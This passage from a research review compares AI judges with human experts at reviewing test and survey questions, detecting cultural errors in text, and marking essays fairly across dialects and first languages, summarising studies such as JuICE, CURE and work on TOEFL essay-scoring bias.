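| Fill-in: question | 3.00 (0.00) | 3.00 (0.00) | 2.83 (0.41) | 2.17 (0.41) | 3.00 (0.00) |
| Fill-in: options | 2.19 (0.41) | 2.86 (0.22) | 3.00 (0.00) | 3.00 (0.00) | 2.97 (0.07) |

The expert was usually the strictest reviewer, and the difference is clearest in the use of the lowest rating:

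| Number of "discard" ratings | Expert | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 multiple-choice items overall | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 multiple-choice passages | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 multiple-choice questions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 180 multiple-choice options | 4 | 3 | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 fill-in passages | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 fill-in options | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

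The expert rejected four of the six fill-in passages, while no model rejected any. Yet the expert rejected none of the six items overall and rated five as needing revision, perhaps because the expert thought a bad passage could be replaced.

Kim and colleagues sorted the expert's written comments into four kinds. Some were about language, including a phrase the expert called "unnecessarily vague scientific jargon" and a term that might be too technical for many pupils. Others were about construction, mostly answers that were too obvious, as in the comment "Answer appears verbatim in the passage." The third kind was about accuracy and fit. For example, one definition did not match the publications the expert had read, and the expert reworded some items that seemed to be on the border between critical thinking and reading comprehension. The fourth kind was about culture, where the expert objected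 to one subject "portrayed in a one-sided positive light" and to a concept whose meaning "varies by culture and perspective".

### Was the expert more discerning, or only stricter?

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models were highly consistent but superficial and too lenient, while the expert caught subtle flaws. "Consistent" here means that a model's ratings varied little from item to item, which is not a strength if the items vary in quality. The o3-mini model gave all 180 multiple-choice options the top rating, so its ratings don't distinguish better options from worse ones.

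The study did not test whether the models would give the same ratings if run again. In *Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items*, a companion paper on the 18 multiple-choice items, Kim, Khalil and Shin used settings that minimise random variation but never ran the models twice. The ratings of the fill-in items hint at some inconsistency. All six items used the same question format, and the expert gave all six questions the top rating, while GPT-4o marked down one and o1-mini marked down five. The expert was more consistent here, though the models' lower ratings might be justified, since a question can suit one passage better than another.

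The models were sometimes stricter than the expert. GPT-4o rejected 28 of the 180 multiple-choice options, while the expert rejected only four. The paper does not explain this difference. GPT-4o may have marked some options down for being wrong answers, even though most options in a multiple-choice question are meant to be wrong. The o1-mini model rated 18 of the 24 items as needing changes, compared with 17 for the expert. It is unclear whether they were the same items, because the paper compares the distributions of ratings and does not measure agreement item by item.

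The expert's comments are better evidence of discernment than the ratings are, but neither paper counts how many of these objections the models also raised. The criteria in the models' prompt covered relevance, clarity, cognitive demand and plausible wrong options, but not culture. The expert worked from similar guidelines and raised culture anyway, which is a real advantage, though a model might do better if asked about it directly. The prompt also included an instruction to compare each item with "high-quality reference items" but supplied none, whereas an expert can remember some.

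All four models are now several generations old. A more basic problem is that only one expert took part, in one round of review, so the data can't show whether that expert had good judgement or was just strict.

### When two physicians review the same question

A study of medical questions shows how much the choice of expert can matter. Afrin, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Evaluation of AI-Generated Item Drafts in Clinical Assessment*, had ten physicians review 512 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 had drafted. All ten had extensive experience of writing questions for high-stakes exams. Two of them reviewed each draft and decided whether it was a helpful starting point, meaning that it needed only fairly minor changes.

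The strictest physician accepted 47% of drafts and the most lenient accepted 89%. Some of that range may come from differences between the drafts, because different pairs reviewed different topics. But the two physicians in a pair saw the same drafts, and they agreed on only 67% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.22. The physicians had received written guidelines and attended a joint training session beforehand.

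Afrin's team then used GPT-4 as a reviewer. The most successful prompt contained a list of criteria and two rated examples with the physicians' reasons. With it, GPT-4 judged 59% of the drafts correctly, whereas calling every draft helpful would have scored 55%. Smaller models trained on the physicians' ratings did little better. The test was hard for a lenient reviewer because it counted a draft as unhelpful if either physician had rejected it.

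Comparing GPT-4 with one physician at a time is fairer, and the published figures allow a rough calculation. When one physician rejected a draft, the other also rejected it 45% of the time, while GPT-4 rejected it about 25% of the time. GPT-4's leniency explains only part of this gap. It rejected about 18 of the 68 drafts that both physicians rejected, and about 36 of the 280 that both accepted. So GPT-4 was only about twice as likely to reject a draft that both physicians rejected as one that both accepted.

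In one draft, GPT-4 missed problems that a physician found. The case described a patient on a medication known to cause acute kidney injury, but the keyed answer was about blood and protein in the urine, which such patients may or may not have. The patient was also short of breath, but the draft gave no further findings about this. The physician pointed out that if the cause was fluid overload, an examination would probably have found crackles in the lungs. GPT-4 called the question "clear, concise, and relevant" and suggested a change to the format of the answer. Its explanations were on average 4.6 times as long as the physicians', so length is a poor sign of a careful review. GPT-4 had also written the drafts it reviewed, which Afrin and colleagues think may partly explain why it found them so clear.

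### AI, novice and expert reviewers of survey questions

Survey questions have no answer key, but they can have many of the same faults as test questions, including vague wording, overlapping options and mistaken assumptions about the reader. In *Survey question evaluation at scale*, a University of Essex working paper, Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026) compared reviewers of 118 draft questions. Each reviewer used a standard checklist with 27 yes-or-no decisions about possible problems.

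On average, GPT-4 reported 3.5 problems per question, student novices 6.3 and the main expert 12.1. The students were reviewing questions they had written, which might have made them less critical. However, an untrained research assistant found about as many problems as they did in a subset of 30 questions.

GPT-4 caught 22% of the problems that the expert reported, and the students caught 37%. GPT-4 was better than the students at spotting complex wording and faulty instructions, but much worse at spotting sensitive wording, missing answer options and questions whose honest answer might be embarrassing. It reported at least one problem with the answer options for 28% of questions, compared with 68% for the students and 94% for the expert. About three-quarters of GPT-4's reports matched the expert's, compared with the roughly 45% that would have matched if it had reported problems at random.

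The main expert was strict, however, and Roberts and colleagues do not treat her reviews as the truth. Earlier research suggests that the checklist leads reviewers to report too many problems. On the subset of 30 questions, the three experts reported averages of 11.3, 7.3 and 10.6 problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 6.1, not far below the most lenient expert. It also agreed with that expert on 74% of decisions, about as often as the other two experts did (73% and 71%). Part of this agreement is to be expected, because two reviewers who report few problems will agree on all the decisions where neither reports one.

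Claude's results also weaken the idea that AI reviewers miss whatever depends on social context. The checklist includes several problems that can bias people's answers, such as sensitive content, pressure to give a respectable answer, and demands on memory. Claude caught 62% of the problems of this kind that the main expert reported, compared with 21% for GPT-4, 42% for the novices and 67% for the experts. The sample was small, at thirty questions. It also isn't certain which version of Claude produced the result, because one table note names an older version. Claude did worse than GPT-4 on some purely linguistic problems.

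### Which faults do AI reviewers catch?

When researchers plant faults in test questions, they can count how many a reviewer misses without relying on an expert's opinion. Degiovanni, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM-as-a-Judge Validators for Assessing the Quality of Educational Exams*, planted faults in multiple-choice questions from a public collection of school material. In some questions they marked a wrong option as correct. In others they changed the stated grade, labelling questions for grades 1 to 6 as grade 12 and questions for grades 7 to 12 as grade 1. They tested 17 models. The table gives the share of planted faults found by the two models that did best overall.

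| What the fault should affect | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the key | 85% | 92% |
| Difficulty for the grade | 88% | 95% |
| Fit with what the grade should learn | 68% | 53% |
| Pupils' background knowledge | 40% | 22% |
| Time needed | 25% | 36% |

Both models raised few false alarms. Degiovanni and colleagues conclude that models are good at objective checks and weaker on those that may need information missing from the prompt, such as a detailed curriculum. That is plausible, but the test exaggerates the difference. The models received a lesson and a worked solution with each question, which makes a wrong answer key much easier to spot, and a gap of many school years is hard to overlook. The low figures are also partly due to the scoring. Grade 12 pupils have the background knowledge for a primary-school question, so a model is correct to report no problem there,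 but the scoring counts this as a miss.

*LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) reports a test of AI set-ups on 20 survey questions with deliberate flaws. The best set-up found 75% of them with few false alarms, but the result depended heavily on the prompt and the model.

Naturally occurring faults seem harder to find. Moore and Diana describe a dental-education study by Wu and colleagues in which two experts found 44 faults in 43 questions. GPT-4 caught 12 of them. It found all seven duplicates, but only three of eight faulty wrong options, one of six wrong or missing answers and one of 23 off-topic questions.

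Exam questions written by educators pose a further difficulty because most break few rules. Balepur and colleagues had models check such questions against the 19 rules, one rule at a time. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 87% of decisions, but a reviewer who never reported a fault would have agreed on 93%. GPT-5's false alarms must therefore have outnumbered the faults it correctly found. In the other studies, by contrast, models reported too few faults. Asking about each rule separately, with examples of questions that break it, may make a model more likely to report a fault. If so, leniency depends partly on how the reviewer is asked.

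Results vary widely from rule to rule. Moore and Diana report F1 scores for SAQUET, a checking program that combines fixed rules with a language model and that Moore helped to develop. An F1 score is high only if a reviewer finds most of the real faults and raises few false alarms. Across five subjects, SAQUET scored between 0.80 and 1.00 at spotting "all of the above" options, but between 0.00 and 0.58 for ambiguous wording and between 0.00 and 0.46 for questions with more than one right answer. The exact scores mean little because some of these faults were rare, with only 12 examples of a second right answer among 271 questions.

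*Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* (Aydin, Coşkun and Hamal, 2026) found a similar contrast in 85 exam questions that three models and three experts reviewed. According to Moore and Diana, two of the models agreed closely with the experts about which questions used negative wording (a kappa of 0.90). Agreement was only 0.12 to 0.38 on whether a question matched its intended learning outcome.

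AI reviewers are most reliable, then, when a fault has a recognisable form, like a duplicate or a negative, or when two things in the prompt contradict each other, like a key and a worked solution. Many of the faults they miss involve something missing. The kidney question lacked an examination finding, the survey questions lacked answer options that some people would need, and the one-sided passage presumably lacked another side. To notice what is missing, a reviewer has to know what a complete question would contain or imagine someone trying to answer it. Similarly, a reviewer can find a second right answer only by working through every option.

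There are exceptions to this pattern. GPT-4 missed most of the survey questions that asked two things at once, although that fault is visible in the wording. Some of the STAIR-AIG expert's complaints did not require expertise, because an ordinary text search can find an answer that appears word for word in the passage.

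## Can AI judges recognise cultural errors?

AI judges recognise many cultural errors, but they are better at finding mistakes that anyone could look up than those only a local reader would notice. In a large test published in May 2026, the best model overall found 55% of the errors that native speakers had confirmed. The leading models found only 19% to 31% of the errors where necessary context was missing. Most of the evidence concerns everyday writing. In the two studies closest to education, AI judges tended to be harsher than native speakers, so they can also flag cultural faults where local readers find none.

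### Thick and thin errors

The Bangladeshi coffee shop and the pleasant smell of jasmine in Indonesia, described earlier, are both thick errors, which a fact-checker could miss. One story calls the scent of jasmine "typically a harbinger of peace". According to *JuICE*, many Indonesians take a sudden smell of jasmine as a sign that a spirit is present, so a sentence meant to be soothing is eerie. Another response mentions a bachelor's degree in environmental science at Gadjah Mada University, which offers no such degree. This is a thin error because anyone can check the university's list of courses.

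The distinction goes back to *Thick Description*, an essay by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who took the phrase from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle imagined two boys who each quickly close their right eye, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A camera would record the same movement both times. A thin description covers only that movement, while a thick description includes what it means to the people involved.

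*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) applied this idea to AI-generated images. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues asked 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka to judge pictures of their own cultures, and sorted the complaints into five kinds. Some pictures were incorrect, such as those showing Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower with the wrong shape. Some lacked things people expected, such as beaches in pictures of an island. Others showed the wrong region's style of sari, combined things that don't belong together (people boating at a Sikh temple) or had unwelcome connotations (every Pakistani man with a beard).

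Participants often struggled to explain why a picture was wrong, and some said only that "there's a vibe". A better rubric may therefore not solve the problem, since native speakers may not be able to express what they notice as explicit criteria.

### How native speakers built a test for AI judges

*JuICE* tests whether AI judges can find thick and thin errors in text. Three models wrote 1,050 responses, each a story, creative ideas or practical advice set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. This is everyday writing, although education was one of six topics for the stories and ideas. Each country had 150 responses in English, and the last three had another 150 each in Korean, Indonesian and Bengali respectively. Another model then corrected the grammar so that simple slips would not dominate the results.

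Two native speakers read each response independently, highlighted any words that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. They came from a group of 44 who had all spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. Two AI judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, did the same task.

In a second stage, each native speaker checked the errors that the other had found, and both checked the errors that the AI judges had found. An error stayed in the collection only if everyone who checked it agreed. After the researchers merged duplicates, 7,470 errors remained, about 40% of them thick.

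| | Native speakers | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average errors reported per response, before checking | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Thick errors as a share of those found | 46.5% | 24.0% | 39.1% |

Thick errors made up a larger share of what people found than of what Gemini found, which suggests that people are more sensitive to them. But Gemini probably found more thick errors than a typical native speaker, because it reported about twice as many errors overall and the native speakers accepted most of its reports. They had missed many errors that were recognisable once someone pointed them out.

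The American responses were an exception, because native speakers reported more errors in them than either AI judge did, and 70% of the errors they found were thick. These responses contained relatively few language mistakes, and *JuICE* suggests that this left readers freer to notice cultural ones. If so, the human advantage may be largest in well-written text, as most published test material should be.

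### How many errors did the judges find?

The researchers then asked other models to find the errors, and scored the results with three measures:

Precision = reported errors that match a confirmed error ÷ all reported errors

Recall = confirmed errors that the judge found ÷ all confirmed errors

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A report counted as a match if it overlapped enough with the words of a confirmed error. A judge that highlighted every sentence would have high recall but low precision, while one that reported only the most obvious error would have high precision but low recall, and both would have a low F1.

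Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1 (0.51), with a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.55. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 reported fewer errors, so its precision was higher (0.55) but its recall was only 0.36, for an F1 of 0.44.

The table shows recall for five kinds of error, as a range across the six models with the best F1 scores.

| Kind of error | Type | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, spelling or wrong word | Thin | 0.36–0.72 |
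| False statement about a culture | Thin | 0.38–0.69 |
| Claim too broad or too narrow for the culture | Thick | 0.28–0.47 |
| Wrong connotation | Thick | 0.25–0.55 |
| Missing context | Thick | 0.19–0.31 |

As with test questions, the judges were worst at noticing omissions. One response, for example, listed Indonesia's minority religions but left out Catholicism and Confucianism, both of which the state recognises. This may be partly because an omission has no obvious place to highlight. But even in a simpler test, where the models only had to say whether a given sentence contained an error, the leading models' recall for missing context was 0.10 to 0.31.

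The F1 scores probably understate how well the judges perform. The collection does not contain every error in the responses, so when a judge correctly reports an error that is missing from it, the report counts as a false alarm. When native speakers checked reports from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, they agreed with 84% to 93% of them on average, depending on the country and language. Gemini 3.1 Pro is unlikely to be so much worse than Gemini 3 Pro that more than half its reports are wrong, so its measured precision of 0.46 is probably too low.

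Recall, by contrast, may be overstated for the newer Gemini and GPT models, because closely related models found many of the errors in the collection, and related models may detect similar errors. On the errors that native speakers had found, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, at 0.48, which means it missed about half of them.

Looking up facts did not solve the problem. The researchers had a model extract the cultural claims in each sentence and check them against Wikipedia or Google Search. This reached an F1 of only 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google. In 2,122 sentences, the search supported a claim even though native speakers had confirmed an error in the surrounding passage. One response correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief, but used it as if it were specifically about mourning the dead. The feeling is much broader, and a search that confirms the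 definition won't reveal the misuse.

Across 14 models, average F1 was highest for Bengali responses about Bangladesh (0.42) and lowest for American ones (0.21), even though the models have learned from so much American writing. The most likely reason is that the Bengali responses contained many straightforward language mistakes, which are easier to find than cultural ones. The scores therefore don't show which culture the models understand best.

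Comparing thick and thin errors within each setting is more informative. Average recall was 3 to 10 percentage points lower for thick errors in all seven settings. The gap is modest partly because the weaker models missed so many errors of both types. Models built for particular countries or regions did no better than the best general ones, even in their own languages.

### Does it help to explain what a thick error is?

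A judge might miss thick errors because it lacks the cultural knowledge, or because it hasn't been told that they count as errors. *JuICE* investigated this by varying the instructions given to Gemma 4, the best downloadable model in the main comparison. The basic prompt asked it to find cultural or linguistic errors. Other versions added definitions of the seven kinds of error, example paragraphs with their errors marked, or both.

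With both definitions and examples, recall rose by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. But precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52, so F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. On average, the added guidance also raised recall for thick errors by 12 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 for Gemini 3 Flash, but their F1 scores fell slightly.

The models evidently had some relevant knowledge that the basic prompt did not bring out. It is less clear how many of the extra reports were wrong, because some that matched no confirmed error may still have been correct. A school might accept more false alarms to catch more real errors if a teacher checks the problems the AI judge suggests, but the trade would be worse if the judge's verdict were final.

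When Gemma was given only examples of thin errors, its recall fell in four of the five thick categories. A rubric illustrated mainly with spelling mistakes and factual slips could therefore make an AI judge less likely to report the faults that are already hardest for it to detect.

### Which native speakers?

The annotators in *JuICE* came mainly from universities. Eight of the ten Koreans and ten of the 14 Bangladeshis were under 25, and 13 of the Bangladeshis were men. Older readers, or readers with less formal education, might have objected to different things.

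Even people with similar backgrounds disagreed. The second native speaker accepted 87% of the errors the first reported in Bengali responses, but only 64% of those in American ones, where thick errors were most common. Requiring everyone to agree makes the collection more trustworthy but removes the most disputed cases, so an AI judge gets no credit for reporting an error that only some readers recognise.

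Qadri and colleagues saw similar disputes in their workshops. Some Pakistani participants wanted fewer pictures of women in traditional dress because these made the country look backward. Others thought the pictures represented the culture and should stay. Judgements also change with time. One Indian participant objected to a picture of Punjabi women with covered heads because it would have been right for her mother's generation but was now out of date. An AI judge that passes such a picture may lack current knowledge, or its verdict may match that of a different local reader.

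The line between thick and thin is also uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted most of the errors in *JuICE* into categories, and on a sample of 191 it agreed moderately with human sorting (kappa 0.56). People agreed with one another only slightly more (0.59). The differences in recall between neighbouring categories therefore deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

### When an AI judge matches human raters

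Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, report much better results for an AI judge. Their material is also non-educational. Ten models answered questions about everyday social situations, such as whether a behaviour would be acceptable in a given country or religious group, and explained their reasoning. GPT-5 then scored the explanations on, for example, whether they interpreted a symbol correctly or took account of the particular group.

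Three trained people rated 400 of the answers with the same rubrics. GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81, depending on the quality being rated. GPT-5 agreed with the human raters on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.79) almost as closely as they agreed with each other (0.82).

These figures are compatible with the poor recall in *JuICE*, because ranking whole answers is easier than finding each fault in them. If a judge finds exactly half the errors in four stories containing 2, 4, 8 and 12 errors, its counts of 1, 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with the true numbers. A judge could even miss every thick error and still rank the stories well, if the stories with many thick errors also had many thin ones. But it would then do badly on text after an editor had removed the thin errors.

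The judge in Vo and Koyejo's study also had more help, because its prompts supplied the relevant cultural norm or symbol. For one of the qualities, GPT-5 had to decide whether an explanation contained all the essential elements of a written norm, which turns much of a contextual judgement into a comparison of two texts. The human raters probably depended on the written norms too, since three people can't have had first-hand knowledge of all the countries involved (one of the four datasets covers 145). The high correlations therefore show that GPT-5 can apply a written cultural norm, but not that it would notice an unstated one.

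GPT-5 and the human raters still disagreed strongly on 78 of the 400 answers. In 38% of these cases, the difficulty was a fine distinction between groups within a country. In 32%, cultural norms conflicted and GPT-5 did not recognise which one local people would put first. In 24%, it confused length with logical coherence. This last problem was the easiest to correct, and adjusting the scores for length raised the correlation for coherence from 0.75 to 0.81. The other two kinds of disagreement are harder to fix this way because they depend on knowledge of the particular community.

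### Teaching material and exam-style questions

In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) built AI tutors to teach ten African languages, including Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, to English-speaking beginners. Native speakers and GPT-5.2 scored a sample of tutoring exchanges on four criteria: whether the tutor did what the learner asked, how complete the teaching was, how accurate the language and culture were, and how naturally the exchange read.

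The native speakers generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.2. The difference was largest for accuracy and for the completeness of the teaching, and smaller for how naturally the exchange read. The reverse happened with draft test questions, where AI reviewers gave better ratings overall and one expert objected to a one-sided cultural portrayal.

Belay and colleagues suggest that the AI judge underestimates teaching quality and cultural nuance in these languages. The rubric may also have contributed to the gap in scores. For full marks on completeness, it requires a clear explanation, several examples and a practice prompt or similar support. A judge that applies this literally will deduct marks from a good short answer that a native speaker would accept. The native speakers may also have been too generous. They knew the languages but were not necessarily language teachers, and a comparison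 of average scores cannot show which side judged individual exchanges better.

A Turkish study found even harsher judging of data used to test and train AI models. Cengiz, Sever and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Benchmark Datasets for Low-Resource Languages*, took 100 examples from each of 17 Turkish datasets, many of them translated from English. Three people and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2) judged each example on six criteria, including grammar, fluency and fit with Turkish cultural common sense. The researchers then compared the majority verdict of the people with that of the AI judges. The two agreed least often on culture and fluency, and most often on technical terms.

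One of the datasets, MMLU-Pro-TR, consists of exam-style multiple-choice questions that a model translated from English. The human majority found at least 90% of the 100 sampled questions culturally acceptable, but the AI majority agreed with the human verdict on only 16%. The AI majority must therefore have rejected at least 74 of the questions. On a set of news summaries, the two majorities agreed about culture 93% of the time.

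The rejections may stem partly from the written guidelines, under which culturally irrelevant content, such as foreign legal systems or measurements in feet and gallons, does not comply. The AI judges may have applied that rule to questions where a Turkish reader would see no problem, or rejected physics questions because they contained nothing Turkish. In test design, either mistake would make reviewers spend time defending sound questions.

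The annotators were mostly undergraduates. All three models date from 2024, so current models might do better. But on most of the datasets, the three models hardly agreed with one another about culture, with kappas below 0.2, so their verdicts did not come from a shared standard that the students had overlooked. Agreement between the human annotators fell below that level in only three of 102 comparisons across all the criteria.

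## Do AI judges treat dialect and second-language writing fairly?

An AI judge is unfair if it gives different marks to work of equal quality because of the writer's dialect or first language, or the language of the answer. The evidence is mixed. One model gave East Asian students lower marks than European students whom examiners had placed in the same band, and two others took marks off for informal English despite instructions to ignore it. Several other tests, including a large one from October 2026, found no reliable difference. Most of the evidence on dialect comes from tasks other than marking.

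Whether a language error should lower a mark depends on what the test is meant to measure. TOEFL tests the English of people who want to study in the language, so a wrong verb form ought to count. In a science test, the same error should not matter if the meaning is clear. Many essays fall in between. The GCSE creative writing question described earlier has separate marks for technical accuracy, so a spelling mistake should lower those marks but not the marks for content and organisation. Dialect is harder, because a double negative breaks the rules of standard English but follows those of African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. If a rubric lists only "correct grammar", the marker has to decide which rules apply.

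### Why a raw gap does not settle it

Human markers often give one group of students higher average marks than another, for reasons that can include schooling and years spent learning English. An AI judge that follows human marks will reproduce that gap. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, for example, describes demographic bias as minimal even though ChatGPT gave Black students lower scores than Asian students.

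Measuring how many marks each group loses when an AI judge replaces the human seems better, but it can also mislead, as an invented example with two groups of ten essays shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays that the human marked 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Essays that the human marked 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Judge 1's marks for those essays | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Average loss under judge 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
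| Judge 2's marks for those essays | 2.5 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
| Average loss under judge 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Judge 1 treats the two groups identically, giving a 3 to every essay that human markers gave a 3, and a 4 to every essay they gave a 5. Group B still loses more marks on average because it has more strong essays, whose marks are lowered by range compression. Judge 2 lowers both groups' average marks by the same amount, but gives a writer in group A a lower mark than an equally good writer in group B. Only a comparison of essays with the same human mark shows which judge treats equally good writers differently.

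A well-known 2024 study has this problem. Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, had GPT-4o score 13,121 school essays from 1 to 6. According to The Hechinger Report, GPT-4o's average score was 2.8, while the human average was 3.7. The gap was about 1.1 points for Asian American students and about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students.

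Asian American students also had the highest human marks, averaging 4.3, and GPT-4o rarely gave top marks, awarding three 6s compared with the human markers' 732. Asian American students were 0.6 points above the overall average on the human marks and 0.4 above it on GPT-4o's. This is less compression than the OpRaise models showed, so compression alone could account for the extra loss.

Compression doesn't explain the other groups' marks as well. The essays came from PERSUADE, a public collection, and *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026) reports the human marks for most of the half that GPT-4o didn't mark. White students averaged 3.1, Hispanic students 2.8 and Black students 2.6. If the order was the same in the half that GPT-4o marked, a judge that only compressed its marks should have lowered white students' marks more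 than Black or Hispanic students'. GPT-4o lowered all three groups' marks by about the same amount. The figures are too rounded to prove anything, but there may have been a small penalty for Black and Hispanic students that the headline about Asian Americans obscured.

### Writers with the same human mark

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, compared an AI judge's scores for writers with different first languages whose essays human raters had placed in the same band (low, medium or high). The study used 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 for each of 11 first languages. The judge was Gemma 3, a downloadable model that Gayed had trained further on 480 other TOEFL essays with human marks. It scored each essay from 0 to 5.

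In every band, speakers of European languages (French, German, Italian and Spanish) scored higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.33 points in the medium band, 0.30 in the high band and 0.21 in the low band. Of the essays that human raters had placed in the high band, the model also placed 86% of those by German speakers there, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. In the low band, it placed 52% of the European group's essays in a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

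The mix of first languages in the training essays does not seem to explain why the model marked some groups lower than others. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of essays (56 and 52), but the model marked Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed also cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, in which a trained version of GPT-3.5 was lenient towards all four language groups tested and most lenient towards German speakers.

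The bands are wide, though, and the public data do not include the exact human scores. 61% of German speakers' essays were in the high band, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers', so a typical German speaker's medium essay was probably nearer the top of the medium band. Human marks also vary by chance. When a writer from a high-scoring group gets a middling mark, the marker is a little more likely to have been harsh, and an accurate second marker would tend to give a higher mark.

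A rough calculation suggests that differences in essay quality and luck would together explain a little over half of the 0.33-point gap. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, the published shares imply that the European group's medium essays were about 0.1 points better on average than the East Asian group's. If human marking is fairly reliable, luck would add about another 0.1. The rest could be bias, but Gayed leaves that question open until someone compares the model's scores with the exact human ones.

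Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to mark 5,592 PERSUADE essays for which they had the exact human marks. In a separate session, they asked it to guess whether each writer was a native speaker of English. Among the essays where it guessed correctly, first language was related to the marking error even after allowing for the human mark (0.093 on an index where 0 means no relation). There was no reliable relation among the essays where it guessed wrongly or declined to guess. Gender made almost no difference in either case.

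The non-native writers who are easiest to recognise probably make the most typical learner errors, and those errors could affect the mark directly, so this result does not mean that GPT-4o works out who a student is and marks accordingly. A larger marking error also doesn't always mean a lower mark. Non-native speakers wrote only 561 of the essays, and two-thirds of those were on one topic, distance learning.

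Some studies have found little or no bias. Yang's team cites a 2023 test by Yancey and colleagues in which GPT-4's marking showed no significant bias by gender or first language. Badola and colleagues trained a small language model on human-marked PERSUADE essays, and it marked every ethnic group slightly generously, by 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations. The 0.03 difference between groups is negligible, but these are whole-group averages and could hide differences between equally good writers, as judge 2's averages did.

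### One answer in different English

Researchers can avoid comparing unequal groups by rewriting the same answer in different styles. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing. They then made three more versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one with informal language and one with non-native phrasing. They had Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 mark every version out of 10, and explicitly told them to judge only the content and not to penalise style or non-standard English.

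| Average marks lost on essays | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In maths and programming the losses were close to zero. Only one was statistically significant, a loss of 0.40 marks from Qwen for non-native phrasing in maths. The maths answers included lines like "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides", which the models could check against the solution. An essay has no such solution, so its wording may influence a judge's view of the argument.

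The essay result is worrying because the models were told to ignore exactly these differences. However, the rewriting may also have changed the content. Slang can make an argument vaguer, and no human marked the rewritten versions, so a teacher given the same instructions might have lowered the marks too. Both models date from 2024.

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, ran a larger test on newer models and found no significant preference for native-like English. They took 504 papers submitted to an AI conference and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one twice, once in the style of a native English writer and once in the style of a non-native writer. Six models then reviewed both versions. GPT-5.5 scored the native version higher for 17% of papers, the non-native version higher for 14%, and both the same for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the native version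 higher for 19% and the non-native version higher for 21%.

The test could detect a bias, because GPT-5.5 preferred the native-like version 6.8 times as often as the other when the researchers told it to give substantial weight to linguistic style. But the non-native versions were correct, publishable English with a narrower vocabulary and less varied sentences, whereas Jadhav's versions contained real mistakes and slang. The two results are consistent if AI judges react to errors and informality more than to plain but correct English, though the difference in models could also explain why the results differ.

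AI reviewers of research papers might be fairer than human ones. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave the same scientific abstracts lower ratings when the English was less native-like. That evidence is preliminary, and nobody has compared the two kinds of reviewer on the same texts.

The models did respond strongly to confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a confidently worded version above a cautious one for 40% of papers, and below it for 6%. This could indirectly disadvantage some second-language writers, because research has found that second-language writers express certainty with less range and precision than native writers. A student who writes "this may perhaps suggest" out of habit could get a lower mark than one who makes the same argument more confidently.

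Research on dialect mostly shows why unfair judgements are likely. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models text in African American English, and all six tended to prefer a continuation in standard American English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that models answer multiple-choice questions less accurately when the questions use non-standard grammar. An AI judge with these tendencies might treat dialect as a mistake, or fail to credit a point because it misread the sentence. Neither study involved marking. Future marking experiments will need real dialect writing, because the first study cites evidence that automatic rewriting into dialect underestimates the effects.

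### Feedback on the same essay

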